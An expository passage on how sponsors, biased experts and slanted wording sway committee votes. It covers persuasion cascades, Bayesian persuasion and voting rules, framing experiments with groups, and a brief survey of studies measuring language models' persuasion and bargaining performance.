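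So far every member has heard the same thing. In *Consensus building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) studied a sponsor who decides which members get a detailed report on a project, and in what order. The report is accurate, and a member who studies it learns whether he or she would gain from the project. But studying it takes effort, so a member may prefer to rely on a colleague's opinion.

Say that a committee has two members and both must approve. Each will gain or lose 10 points if the project goes ahead, and studying the report costs 2 points. A member deciding alone falls into one of four groups, depending on how likely he or she thinks a gain is:

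| Initial chance of gaining | What the member does |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Rejects the project without studying the report |
| 20% to 50% | Studies the report if offered it, otherwise rejects the project |
| 50% to 80% | Studies the report if offered it, otherwise approves the project |
| Above 80% | Approves the project without studying the report |

Suppose the second member has a 40 per cent chance of gaining, and any project that is good for the second member is also good for the first. The sponsor would like to give the report only to the first member, who is more favourable, and hope that the second follows.

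| First member's chance of gaining | Who studies the report | Chance that the project passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | First member | 60% |
| 70% | First member | 70% |
| 85% | Second member | 40% |

In the first two rows, the first member's approval is enough to persuade the second. If the first member had a 70 per cent chance of gaining and approves after studying the report, the second member's chance of gaining rises from 40 to 57 per cent, and the second approves without studying it. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. In the last row, the first member is so keen that he or she approves without studying the report. That approval gives the second member no information, so the sponsor has to let the second member study the report and decide.

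The second member does not lose by following a colleague, but might do better by studying the report. In the 70 per cent case, following is worth 1 point on average and studying the report would be worth 2. The sponsor keeps the second member from studying the report by not offering it.

Cascades can also make a larger committee easier to persuade. A single decision-maker with a 15 per cent chance of gaining from a project would reject it without looking at the report. If a colleague with a 25 per cent chance joins, and each has a veto, the colleague will study the report and approve the project a quarter of the time. That approval raises the first person's chance of gaining to 60 per cent, which is enough for the first person to approve it too.

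This depends on members' interests being linked. If one member's gain is unrelated to another's, the sponsor has to persuade each member separately.

Similarly, interest groups mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them. In Schnakenberg's lobbying model, groups do this when access is costly, because the allies they inform then persuade less sympathetic colleagues. *Persuasive lobbying with allied legislators* adds that legislators who are too close to the group cannot persuade a majority of their peers, the same limit that Caillaud and Tirole found.

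### Opposed experts

One possible remedy for a biased expert is to consult another with the opposite bias. In the bridge example, the manager could ask two engineers separately and threaten to choose a budget that both would hate if their answers differed. Each would then tell the truth if he or she expected the other to, but Wolitzky explains that this arrangement is fragile. Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that if each expert is occasionally mistaken and the biases are large enough, no such scheme can reveal everything about a single quantity.

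Two experts are more useful when the decision has two dimensions. If one always wants more money for the bridge and the other always wants more time, the manager can ask the first how long the work will take and the second what it will cost. Neither has a reason to lie about the question they are asked. But Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi found in 2008 that this can fail when the choice on one dimension limits the choice on the other. If a long schedule rules out a large budget, the first expert has a reason to understate the time needed.

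Adding still more experts does not solve the problem. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) studies experts whose interests conflict with the listener's in some circumstances, and proves that the listener cannot learn everything even from an unlimited number of them. As the number of experts grows, each expert's message must carry almost no information.

In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl model experts who each hold a different piece of the information. These experts tell a single listener nothing useful but can reveal everything to several listeners, so advice is sometimes better when a group hears it.

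Adding an opposed expert would not necessarily protect Reyes, Sato and Tembo. A rival who wanted the project rejected could name a different loser, but the members would know the rival's motive and could go on believing the first expert, who is telling the truth. *The downsides of information transmission and voting* (Schnakenberg, 2017) examined three remedies: competition between experts, considering one dimension at a time, and allowing the expert only to endorse or oppose the proposal. None completely prevented harmful persuasion, but the last avoided the worst of it and still let useful advice through. It would work for this panel, because an expert who always says "approve" tells the members nothing about who will lose, so they go back to rejecting the project.

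### Evidence that members can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another family of models, introduced by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a panel knows that a company has tested its product and received a certified safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The company may show the score or keep it private.

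If companies never showed their scores, the panel would assume an average of 50, so any company with more than 50 would gain by showing its score. Silence would then suggest a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so companies with more than 25 would disclose too. The same reasoning repeats until only companies with the worst scores have nothing to gain by disclosure. The panel learns the scores without demanding them because it treats silence as a sign of a low score.

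For this to work, members have to know that the evidence exists. If some companies never ran the test, one with a poor score can pretend that it didn't either. Caillaud and Tirole also found that members don't always become suspicious when a report is withheld. If the sponsor has private information about how members will fare, they may become pessimistic when it doesn't offer them the report, which can force the sponsor to let more of them study it. But the model has another stable outcome, which the sponsor prefers, in which members draw no such conclusion.

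Checkable evidence would not change the rotating-loser panel's decision. If the expert proved who the loser was, the other two members would approve the project with even more confidence.

### Consensus rules

Requiring unanimity protects that panel, because the member named as the loser would vote no and the project would fail. But a rule that makes approval harder also makes rejection easier, which helps an expert who wants the project stopped.

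If the loser loses 1 point instead of 3, each member expects to gain a third of a point without advice, and all three approve. But an expert who opposes the project can name the loser, who vetoes it every time. All three members then miss a project from which each had expected to gain.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh found the same weakness in a model of a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Some jurors care about whether the defendant is technically guilty, and others about whether the defendant deserves punishment. The defence attorney knows how strong the prosecution's case is on each point and needs to win over only one group. In the simplest version, where every strength and every juror's standard of proof is equally likely, the chance of conviction is 25 per cent if the attorney says nothing and about 22 per cent if the attorney credibly concedes the stronger point and stresses the weaker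 one. Both groups are worse off on average with this advice, although either would have benefited from the information if deciding alone.

### How committee members talk in the laboratory

Consensus may also encourage members to be honest with one another. In *The Value of Consensus*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) studied committees whose members all want the right decision but also care how they personally voted. For instance, a scientist advising a drug regulator may want a good drug approved but prefer not to have voted for it in case it turns out to have severe side effects.

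*Why Do Committees Work?* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2023) describes such a game with three members. The correct answer is red or blue, and each member receives a private hint that is right 60 per cent of the time. Members send each other one message, "red" or "blue", and then vote. In one version, everyone earns 40 points if the committee is right, and anyone who votes red earns another 10 whatever happens. A selfish member who thinks the answer is blue would like the other two to vote blue while voting red themselves. This gives members a reason to say "blue" even when their hint was red, or to adjust their messages in other ways.

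The 2017 paper compared majority rule with consensus at two levels of the personal bonus. Under majority rule, Breitmoser and Valasek classified 20 to 26 per cent of participants as free-riders, who tended to say "blue" falsely and vote red. Under consensus they found almost none, because nobody could collect the bonus while the others produced a blue decision. Committees that needed consensus also made the best decision more often. Earlier experiments that let members talk before voting had found either no difference between the rules or an advantage for majority rule, but those members had no personal stake in how they voted.

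Most people were nevertheless more honest than theory predicts. With the 10-point bonus and majority rule, standard theory predicts that a member with a blue hint will report it only 44 per cent of the time. When the bonus is 15 points and a correct decision earns 35, it predicts that messages will become worthless and everyone will vote red. According to the 2023 paper, participants instead tended to tell the truth and to vote with the majority of messages. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv had found much the same in 2011 among committees whose members wanted different decisions.

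Breitmoser and Valasek attribute this mainly to overreaction. Participants correctly judged how honest their colleagues were, but gave the hints and messages far too much weight when they voted. Even three honest messages are weak evidence, because the majority of three hints is right only about 65 per cent of the time. Standard theory, with an allowance for random mistakes, explained about 40 per cent of behaviour, and adding overreaction raised the share to 87 per cent.

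Overreaction helped these committees because it led members to act on shared information instead of pursuing the bonus. It could do harm if the messages came from an outside expert with an interest in the result. Breitmoser and Valasek note that people in other experiments also relied on messages more than they should in theory. Telling a committee about an adviser's bias might not correct this, because participants in the 2023 experiment already knew roughly how far to trust the speakers and still overestimated how informative the messages were. But those speakers were fellow members who shared most of the reward for a correct decision, so the experiment doesn't show how the same people would treat a sponsor who only wanted approval.

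## Designing a truthful test to win a committee's vote

The biased experts in the last section already knew the facts and chose what to say about them. An adviser who doesn't yet know the facts can choose how to investigate them, then report whatever turns up. The design of the test can still steer the people deciding, even though they know where the evidence came from and can trust the report. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes's rule for revising a belief in light of evidence.

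### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the idea with the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full results honestly.

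Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor does best with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating result, judge convicts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
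| Clearing result, judge acquits | 0 | 40 | 40 |

An incriminating result means a 50 per cent chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that half the people she convicts are innocent. If she follows the results, she is right 70 times out of 100, the same as if she acquitted everyone. So the investigation doesn't make her decisions more accurate, although it produces twice as many convictions as a perfect one would.

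The judge is exactly indifferent when she convicts, but *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the sender's success usually doesn't depend on how the receiver breaks ties. The prosecutor could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people so that the judge slightly prefers to convict.

In this example, the highest possible conviction rate is the prior chance of guilt divided by the judge's standard of proof, or 30/50. With a standard of 90 per cent, it would be 30/90, so of 100 defendants the judge would convict all 30 who are guilty and only about three who are innocent. A judge who handed her cases to this stricter colleague would see the right verdict about 97 times out of 100 instead of 70. The improvement comes from the prosecutor having to design a more informative investigation to persuade the colleague, who is no better at reading evidence.

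### What it means to commit to a test

The prosecutor's success depends on commitment. He chooses the investigation before he knows the result, the judge knows what he chose, and he can't change the result afterwards. If he could, he would report every defendant as guilty, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit them all.

Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that this condition can be loosened a little. The prosecutor may withhold some of the result, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he reports. She will then treat silence as a bad sign, just as the panel assumed that an undisclosed safety score was low.

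Some real institutions come close to this. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. These rules stop people from hiding a result or changing a test halfway through, but they leave the choice of test to the party with an interest in the answer.

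### One test, several majorities

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) replaces the judge with a group that votes on a proposal, and the prosecutor with a politician who wants it to pass. In its first example, one of three voters will gain 1.1 points from the proposal and the other two will each lose 1, and each voter is equally likely to be the winner. With no further information, all three would vote no, because each expects to lose 0.3 points on average. If a test revealed the winner, the two losers would vote no, and the proposal would still fail. But if the test identifies only one of the losers, the other two voters each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they vote yes and the proposal always passes.

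A sponsor can also use such a test to pass proposals that are bad for everyone. Take the panel of Reyes, Sato and Tembo, in which naming the one loser won over the other two, and add a fourth possibility:

| What is true | Probability | Reyes | Sato | Tembo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes loses | 0.2 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Sato loses | 0.2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Tembo loses | 0.2 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Everyone loses | 0.4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
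| Average | | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Without evidence, all three members reject the project. If a test fully reveals the truth, two of them approve in each of the first three cases, so the project passes 60 per cent of the time.

The sponsor can do better with a test that has only three possible results, each naming one member who would lose. If only one member would lose, the test names that member. If all three would lose, it names one of them at random. Suppose it names Reyes. There is a 60 per cent chance that Reyes is the only loser and a 40 per cent chance that everyone loses, so Sato and Tembo each expect to gain 0.2 points and vote yes. Whichever member the test names, the other two vote yes for the same reason.

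| What the panel learns | Chance of approval | Each member's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Exactly what is true | 60% | −0.2 |
| The result of the sponsor's test | 100% | −0.6 |

Since every result wins the vote, the sponsor has no reason to falsify one, and commitment isn't strictly necessary here. It becomes necessary if the project is more often bad for everyone. Suppose the fourth possibility, that everyone loses, has a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The test can then name a member at random in at most three-sevenths of the cases where everyone would lose. If it did so more often, the other two members would stop believing it. The project passes 60 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as the prosecutor's. A sponsor who could alter results would name someone in the remaining cases too, and the panel would then reject the project every time.

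### Why members may want a stricter rule

Both versions of this test fail if the vote must be unanimous. The members' results add up to −1 when one member loses and −3 when all of them lose, so the total is always negative. At least one member must therefore expect to lose, whatever a test shows, and that member will vote no.

Alonso and Câmara proved that under unanimity the sponsor's test never leaves any member worse off on average than having no test. Under any weaker rule, fewer members gain from the test than the number of votes needed to pass the proposal, so under simple majority rule a majority never gains. If enough members to pass the proposal did gain, the sponsor could let a few more bad cases pass the test and still keep their votes.

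Stricter rules can also help when members mostly agree. Suppose three members of a drug panel all want to approve good drugs and reject bad ones, but one must be at least 40 per cent confident that a drug is good before approving it, another 50 per cent and the third 75 per cent. Thirty per cent of drugs are good. The company designs the test to get as many approvals as it can.

| Votes needed | Confidence the test must produce | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved |
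|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 30 | 45 |
| Two | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Three | 75% | 30 | 10 |

Every member, even the most lenient, prefers a unanimity rule because the panel still approves every good drug and far fewer bad ones. Alonso and Câmara proved that this holds whenever members rank the possible situations in the same order, from best to worst for the proposal, and would all vote the same way if they knew the truth.

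They also show that, whatever the members' preferences, a majority likes unanimity at least as well as simple majority rule if the panel has an odd number of members and a majority would reject the proposal without a test. If the members also rank the situations in the same order, a majority likes any supermajority rule at least as well as simple majority rule.

These benefits depend on the company redesigning its test to suit the voting rule. If the drug panel switched to unanimity after the company had run a test designed to win two votes, the third member would reject every drug, including the good ones. The panel therefore has to set the rule before the company designs its test.

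A voting rule is easier to enforce than a promise by members to keep majority rule but reject any proposal that lacks a fully revealing test. Alonso and Câmara point out that such a promise would be hard to keep. Faced with a good but incomplete test, a majority would want to approve the proposal, and the minority would struggle to prove in court that the test had fallen short.

### Private results and the decisive vote

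So far every member has seen the same result. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, asked what happens if a drug company runs a separate test for each member of an approval board and shows each member only their own result. She found that the company does no better this way than with one public test, and may do worse.

A vote matters only when it decides the outcome, so a careful voter asks what must be true when their vote is decisive. Suppose three judges decide by majority, and each gets a separate run of the prosecutor's test. If two of them vote according to their results, the third judge's vote is decisive only when those two disagree. One of the two must then have seen a clearing result, which only innocent defendants produce. The third judge should therefore acquit even after an incriminating result, and the prosecutor's design no longer works.

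Wang found that members do at least as well with separate tests as with a public test if the member whose vote is needed to reach the threshold is no harder to persuade than the others on average. If that member is much harder to persuade, separate tests can leave both the company and the board worse off.

Private messages are far more powerful if the sponsor can coordinate them. Heese and Lauermann (2024), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, describe a method from a 2019 paper by Chan, Gupta, Li and Wang. Here is a version for a three-member drug panel that decides by majority, where 30 per cent of drugs are good and each member wants at least a 50 per cent chance before approving one:

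| The drug | How often | What the members privately receive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 99% of good drugs | Three "approve" messages | Passes |
| Good | 1% of good drugs | Two "approve", one "reject" | Passes |
| Bad | 99% of bad drugs | Three "approve" messages | Passes |
| Bad | 1% of bad drugs | One "approve", two "reject" | Fails |

If a member receives "approve" and expects the others to follow their messages, this member's vote is decisive only when the other two received different messages. That combination of two "approve" messages and one "reject" occurs only in the second row, where the drug is good, so the member should vote yes. By the same reasoning, a member who receives "reject" is decisive only when the drug is bad, and should vote no. The panel ends up approving more than 99 per cent of drugs, although 70 per cent are bad and a public test could win approval for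 only 60 per cent.

The scheme fails if approval must be unanimous, because a member's vote is then decisive whenever the other two approve, which happens with nearly all the bad drugs. It would also fail if members compared messages before voting. They would learn almost nothing about the drug from three "approve" messages, so they would reject it.

Chan and colleagues' method requires the sponsor to know what each member wants, but Heese and Lauermann found one that doesn't. Usually the sponsor tells every member the truth, but occasionally almost everyone gets a blank message and a few members get the opposite of the truth. Members expect a lopsided result when everyone has a clear message and a closer one when most messages are blank. A member who imagines casting the deciding vote therefore concludes that most messages were probably blank, in which case their own message is false. They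 vote against it, so in the usual case, where every message is true, the majority makes the wrong choice.

In large elections this method can produce any outcome the sender wants. In one of Heese and Lauermann's numerical examples, a sender gets a group of only 11 voters to choose a fixed option 93 per cent of the time. But they also prove that the same messages can lead to another stable outcome, in which voters make the right choice.

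These methods rely on voters considering when their votes would be decisive. In the experiments on agendas, many people didn't do this at first and voted sincerely. A member of the drug panel who judged the drug on the message "approve" alone would put the chance that it was good at about 30 per cent and vote no, so less sophisticated members would be harder to manipulate. Heese and Lauermann's method is less fragile in large groups. With 199 voters, it still works almost every time if 40 per cent of them vote without considering whether their votes are decisive.

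### Advisers who can't bind themselves, and members who know more

Real advisers can rarely commit as firmly as the prosecutor. A company might announce one study, run several more in private and publish only the helpful ones. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, proved that such a company does worse than it would with full commitment if readers are unsure enough how many extra studies it could run, and if it could gain by running more after the study it would ideally commit to. The second condition fails for the prosecutor. A cleared defendant is certainly innocent, so more tests can't help the prosecutor, and an incriminating result already secures a conviction.

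Sometimes a sender can do without a binding promise. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that senders who choose which verifiable results to show can still bring readers to the same beliefs as they could with a promise, if the chance that they were unable to run any tests is low enough. Readers allow for the selection, and the sender chooses tests with that in mind. Money can also substitute for commitment. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), a sender signs an enforceable contract to give up a large sum whenever the outcome departs from the disclosure plan. This requires someone to establish the truth afterwards, which may take years for a drug or a safety claim.

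Members may also have other sources of evidence. The judge convicts when she is exactly 50 per cent sure of guilt, so even a little independent information after an incriminating result would help her. A sponsor who expects this can allow for it, but must design the test without knowing exactly how members will react. Alonso and Câmara left open what happens when voters gather their own information and discuss it before voting, as most committees do.

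Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example suggests another reason for caution. In it, a lobbyist facing a rational politician commissions either a fully revealing study or none at all, depending on how closely their aims match. In practice, however, industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the intended readers are not fully rational, lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or lobbyists' interests differ from those in the example.

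### Experiments with people

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) reports one of the first laboratory tests of the theory, including a version of the prosecutor's problem. Senders announced a plan for what they would report in each situation, then learned the truth and could secretly revise the plan. Everyone knew the probability that the original plan would count, and the experimenters could vary that probability to change how far the plan bound the sender.

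The theory predicts that when senders can lie, commitment makes their messages more informative, because without it nobody would believe them. When senders can only tell the truth or stay silent, commitment makes their messages less informative, because without it readers would treat silence as bad news and senders would have to reveal everything. With full commitment, both sets of rules should produce the same partly revealing messages.

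Fréchette and colleagues found both effects. But under full commitment, messages were still more informative when senders couldn't lie. Part of the reason seems to be that some senders acted as if their plans didn't bind them. These senders lost credibility when they could lie and revealed more than they needed to when they couldn't. A board that insists on verifiable evidence may therefore learn more than the theory predicts, even from an adviser who has already committed to a test.

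Other experiments made the sender's job easier. Fréchette and colleagues report that senders in Nguyen's 2017 study chose from a short list of ready-made plans, and that a large share chose well, revealing only part of the truth. In a 2019 experiment by Aristidou and colleagues, senders gained more from receivers by designing information than by offering money. Heese and Lauermann cite a 2017 experiment by Kawamura and Vlaseros as evidence that public messages can sway groups of voters.

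### Language models as senders

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, gave five language models persuasion and bargaining problems, including versions of the prosecutor's problem that involved grading students and selling products. They told the models to be rational and self-interested. On problems with known solutions, the answers of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the theoretical solutions at 0.89 and 0.85. The correlations for the three chat models ranged from 0.28 to 0.49.

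Lin and colleagues then had the models negotiate over disclosure plans in repeated games. When o3 always played the sender and proposed first, it averaged 0.66 points out of a possible 0.67, leaving the receiver with almost nothing. When the two sides took turns proposing, the final proposer averaged 0.49. This suggests that much of the sender's advantage comes from proposing the test, and that a board could recover some of it by making its own proposal for what the test should measure.

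In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models argue for controversial claims to another model, which rated its agreement from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1 raised the rating by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. Training a small model by rewarding successful persuasion increased its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38. The choice of listener mattered more than the choice of speaker with a single message, but less over three rounds. For example, one message from DeepSeek-R1 moved one listening model by 1.48 points, more than six times as much as it moved another.

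Although Cheng and You based their design on Bayesian persuasion, their senders knew the truth before writing and had not committed to a test. The results therefore show how well models argue, but provide little evidence of how well they would design a study.

Two more studies, both from 2026, are larger or closer to real cases. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* uses trial records to set up games in which one model plays the prosecution and another the court, which eventually sees all the evidence. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* collected 298,357 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion from five agents, which combined fixed rules with decisions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. None of these four studies asked a model to design a test for a group that would vote on the result.

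## The disease problem given to groups: does discussion correct slanted wording?

People often react differently to the same test result when its wording changes, although a perfectly rational committee would not. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked university students to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. Some students read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die.

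| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

The two certain options are the same, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The two gambles are also the same. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by proposing that each further life saved or lost feels a little less important than the one before. Suppose the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2, so the certain option looks better. When the options are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20 and a two-thirds chance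 of 600 deaths feels like a loss of 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

The Many Labs replication project repeated the problem in 2014 with more than 6,000 people and found the effect again, though at about half its original size. But these people answered alone. Members of oversight bodies talk before they vote, so it seems reasonable to hope that one of them will notice that the two wordings describe the same outcomes.

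### What majority rule does to a slant

Suppose that five people vote on the disease problem without influencing one another, and each is as likely to choose the certain option as Tversky and Kahneman's students were. Under the "saved" wording, the chance that at least three of the five choose it is

10 × 0.72³ × 0.28² + 5 × 0.72⁴ × 0.28 + 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.86.

Replacing 0.72 with 0.22 gives about 0.07 for the "deaths" wording. The change in wording shifts individuals' choices by 50 percentage points and the committee's by 79, although no member has become more biased.

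Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, worked out the consequences of this and several other group decision rules. Majority rule makes a popular choice more popular, for the same reason that a thousand tosses of a slightly weighted coin almost always produce a majority for the favoured side. They compared this effect to the 1992 US presidential election, when a 6-point lead among voters became a 37-point lead in the electoral college.

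The exception is a case in which nearly everyone already agrees. Suppose that some improper influence, such as prejudicial news coverage, makes each juror 10 points more likely to convict. For five jurors deciding by majority, the effect depends on the strength of the rest of the evidence:

| Evidence | One juror's chance of convicting, without and with the influence | Five jurors' chance of convicting |
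|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | 45% and 55% | 41% and 59% |
| Weak | 5% and 15% | 0.1% and 3% |

The influence almost doubles in the balanced case and nearly vanishes in the weak one. Mock jury studies mostly fit this pattern. In a 1990 experiment by MacCoun, a defendant's looks changed individual jurors' conviction rate by 12 points and the rate for four-person juries by 18. In a 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller, a lawyer's obnoxious manner swayed jurors before they deliberated but not afterward. Kaplan and Miller thought discussion had turned the jurors' attention to the evidence. Kerr and colleagues pointed out that the evidence in both of their cases was lopsided, so majority rule alone would have produced the same result.

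A majority vote magnifies slanted wording most when the members of an oversight body are closely divided, which is also when someone has the most to gain from slanting a paper.

### When one member can convince the rest

Some questions have answers that people recognise once they hear them. If one member of a group solves a simple equation and explains the solution, the others will usually accept it, even if they all had a different answer. Psychologists call this "truth wins". Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for it. The members must share a way of judging answers, have enough information and be able to recognise a correct answer. Whoever has the answer must also have the time, ability and motivation to explain it.

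Discussion seems well suited to correcting slanted wording in the disease problem, because a member who notices that the two wordings are equivalent can explain this in one sentence. If each member of a group of five has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

| Members | Majority for the certain option, "saved" wording | Majority for the certain option, "deaths" wording | Chance that someone notices the equivalence |
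|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 81% | 12% | 49% |
| 5 | 86% | 7% | 67% |
| 11 | 94% | 2% | 91% |

A larger group therefore increases the effect of slanted wording under majority rule, but reduces it if one member can convince the rest. If every corrected group of five chose the same way under both wordings, the wording could affect only the 33 per cent of groups that missed the point. It could then shift groups' choices by at most 33 percentage points, compared with 50 for individuals.

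Unfortunately, the argument that convinces a group need not be a correct one. Kerr and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Scott Tindale and colleagues of the conjunction error, which is the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Tindale's team tested people alone, then sorted groups of four by how many members had made the mistake:

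| Members who had avoided the error | Group decisions | Groups that made the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 37% |
| 3 | 65 | 58% |
| 2 | 166 | 69% |
| 1 | 189 | 73% |
| 0 | 131 | 90% |

When three members had the right answer and one had the wrong answer, the group still chose the wrong one more often than not. The wrong answer evidently sounded better in discussion, so the mistaken member could persuade the others, much as a correct member is supposed to.

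Something similar may happen with framing. In a 1987 experiment by McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel, groups of three chose between a safe option and a risky one. When the options were worded as gains, a lone member who preferred safety prevailed over two who preferred risk in five of six groups. When they were worded as losses, a lone member who preferred risk prevailed in six of eight. A sure gain and a chance to escape a loss are both persuasive arguments, so the wording seems to have helped the minority win over the others. The wording had only a weak effect on individuals but a robust one on groups. However, these counts come from very few groups, and the pattern largely disappeared among groups that discussed the question by computer.

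### Experiments with the disease problem

Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups. These covered 15 kinds of bias, seven of which had been studied only once. Groups were more biased than individuals somewhat more often than they were less biased, but no pattern dominated. Results on framing were also mixed. Neale and colleagues (1986) had people answer a version of the disease problem alone and then in groups, and found that the wording affected the groups less.

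In *Framing Effects and Choice Shifts in Group Decision Making*, Paese, Bieser and Tubbs (1993) gave some groups a different wording from the one their members had already read alone. Results varied across the four scenarios. On the disease problem, groups that saw the same wording twice became more sensitive to it, at least when it described gains, while groups that saw the opposite wording the second time became less sensitive.

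Most of these experiments used strangers, but Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, recruited 34 groups of three from student clubs, offices and laboratories. Their version of the problem described an outbreak of West Nile virus that threatened 600 students. In half the groups, members had already answered the question alone, while the other half first saw it as a group.

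| | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Groups | 56% | 82% | 26 points |

Majority rule among three people would turn the individuals' 50 and 80 per cent into 50 and 90, a difference of 40 points. If one member who saw that the wordings were equivalent could always convince the rest, the difference should have shrunk considerably. The groups' actual difference of 26 points lies between these predictions, and 34 groups are too few to choose between them. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was also not significantly different from the individuals' 30 points. Discussion did not reliably lead groups to recognise that the two wordings were equivalent, even though Milch and colleagues had considered this easy to demonstrate.

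The groups' written reasons give some idea of what they discussed instead. Of the 22 groups that never mentioned certainty, 20 chose the gamble, compared with three of the 12 that mentioned it. These groups wrote their reasons after deciding, so some may have been justifying a choice made on other grounds. But spoken arguments for the certain option, recorded during the discussions, also predicted the choice.

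A larger, more recent project supports the same conclusion. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) reports three large experiments with groups on biases that could make leaders more willing to fight, including the tendency to take more risks when options are presented as losses. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and more diverse groups did no better.

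Milch and colleagues also found that wording may affect groups less when members have first decided alone. In a second task, some groups chose between $65 today and a larger sum in three months, while others chose between $75 in three months and a smaller sum today. On a scale where 1 means valuing later money as much as money today, groups new to the question scored 0.94 when asked about delaying the money and 0.57 when asked about getting it sooner. Groups whose members had already decided alone scored 0.67 and 0.79, a difference that could be due to chance. There were only about 15 groups of each kind, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a board secretary who asks members to send in their views before a meeting may change the decision.

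### Putting both wordings in the room

Discussion may work better if members arrive with different descriptions of the problem. In a 2004 experiment by the political scientist James Druckman, some people read one wording, some also read the opposite one, and others discussed the problem in groups. The usual wording effect appeared among people who saw only one version. It mostly disappeared among people who saw both and in groups whose members had read different versions. Discussion reduced the effect less in groups where everyone had read the same version.

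Most committees resemble the last kind of group, because the same office sends every member the same paper. For a problem like this one, the paper can easily state both that 200 people will live and that 400 will die, so members don't have to notice slanted wording themselves.

Unlike the two wordings of the disease problem, the competing descriptions in many policy arguments are not equivalent, so discussion has no equivalence to reveal. One side may describe an extremist group's rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public safety, and both are partly right. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* studied how adults and students respond to competing descriptions of this issue and of urban growth management. The quality of a description mattered more than how often people heard it, and competition changed the influence of framing but did not remove it.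 Letting both sides speak therefore helps less if one of them has a much better description.

Following the wording can also be sensible. Milch and colleagues cite Craig McKenzie's argument that a speaker's choice of words "leaks" information about what the speaker thinks important or unusual. A member who trusts the staff may reasonably take "400 people will die" as a hint that the certain option is a poor one. This becomes a problem when the party under review writes the paper, since it can give the hint deliberately.

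### From the risky shift to group polarisation

Psychologists already had reason to doubt that discussion would moderate people's views. In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise someone facing a dilemma, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid but uncertain one. Participants named the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk. Groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone, a result that became known as the risky shift.

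Later researchers found problems on which groups became more cautious instead. In both kinds of shift, groups usually moved further towards the side their members already favoured. Psychologists now call this group polarisation.

Majority voting alone can account for some of the difference between groups and individuals. If 60 per cent of people favour a risk, about 68 per cent of five-member committees will vote for it, even if nobody changes their mind. But when researchers ask members for their private opinions afterwards, those have often shifted too, which majority voting cannot explain.

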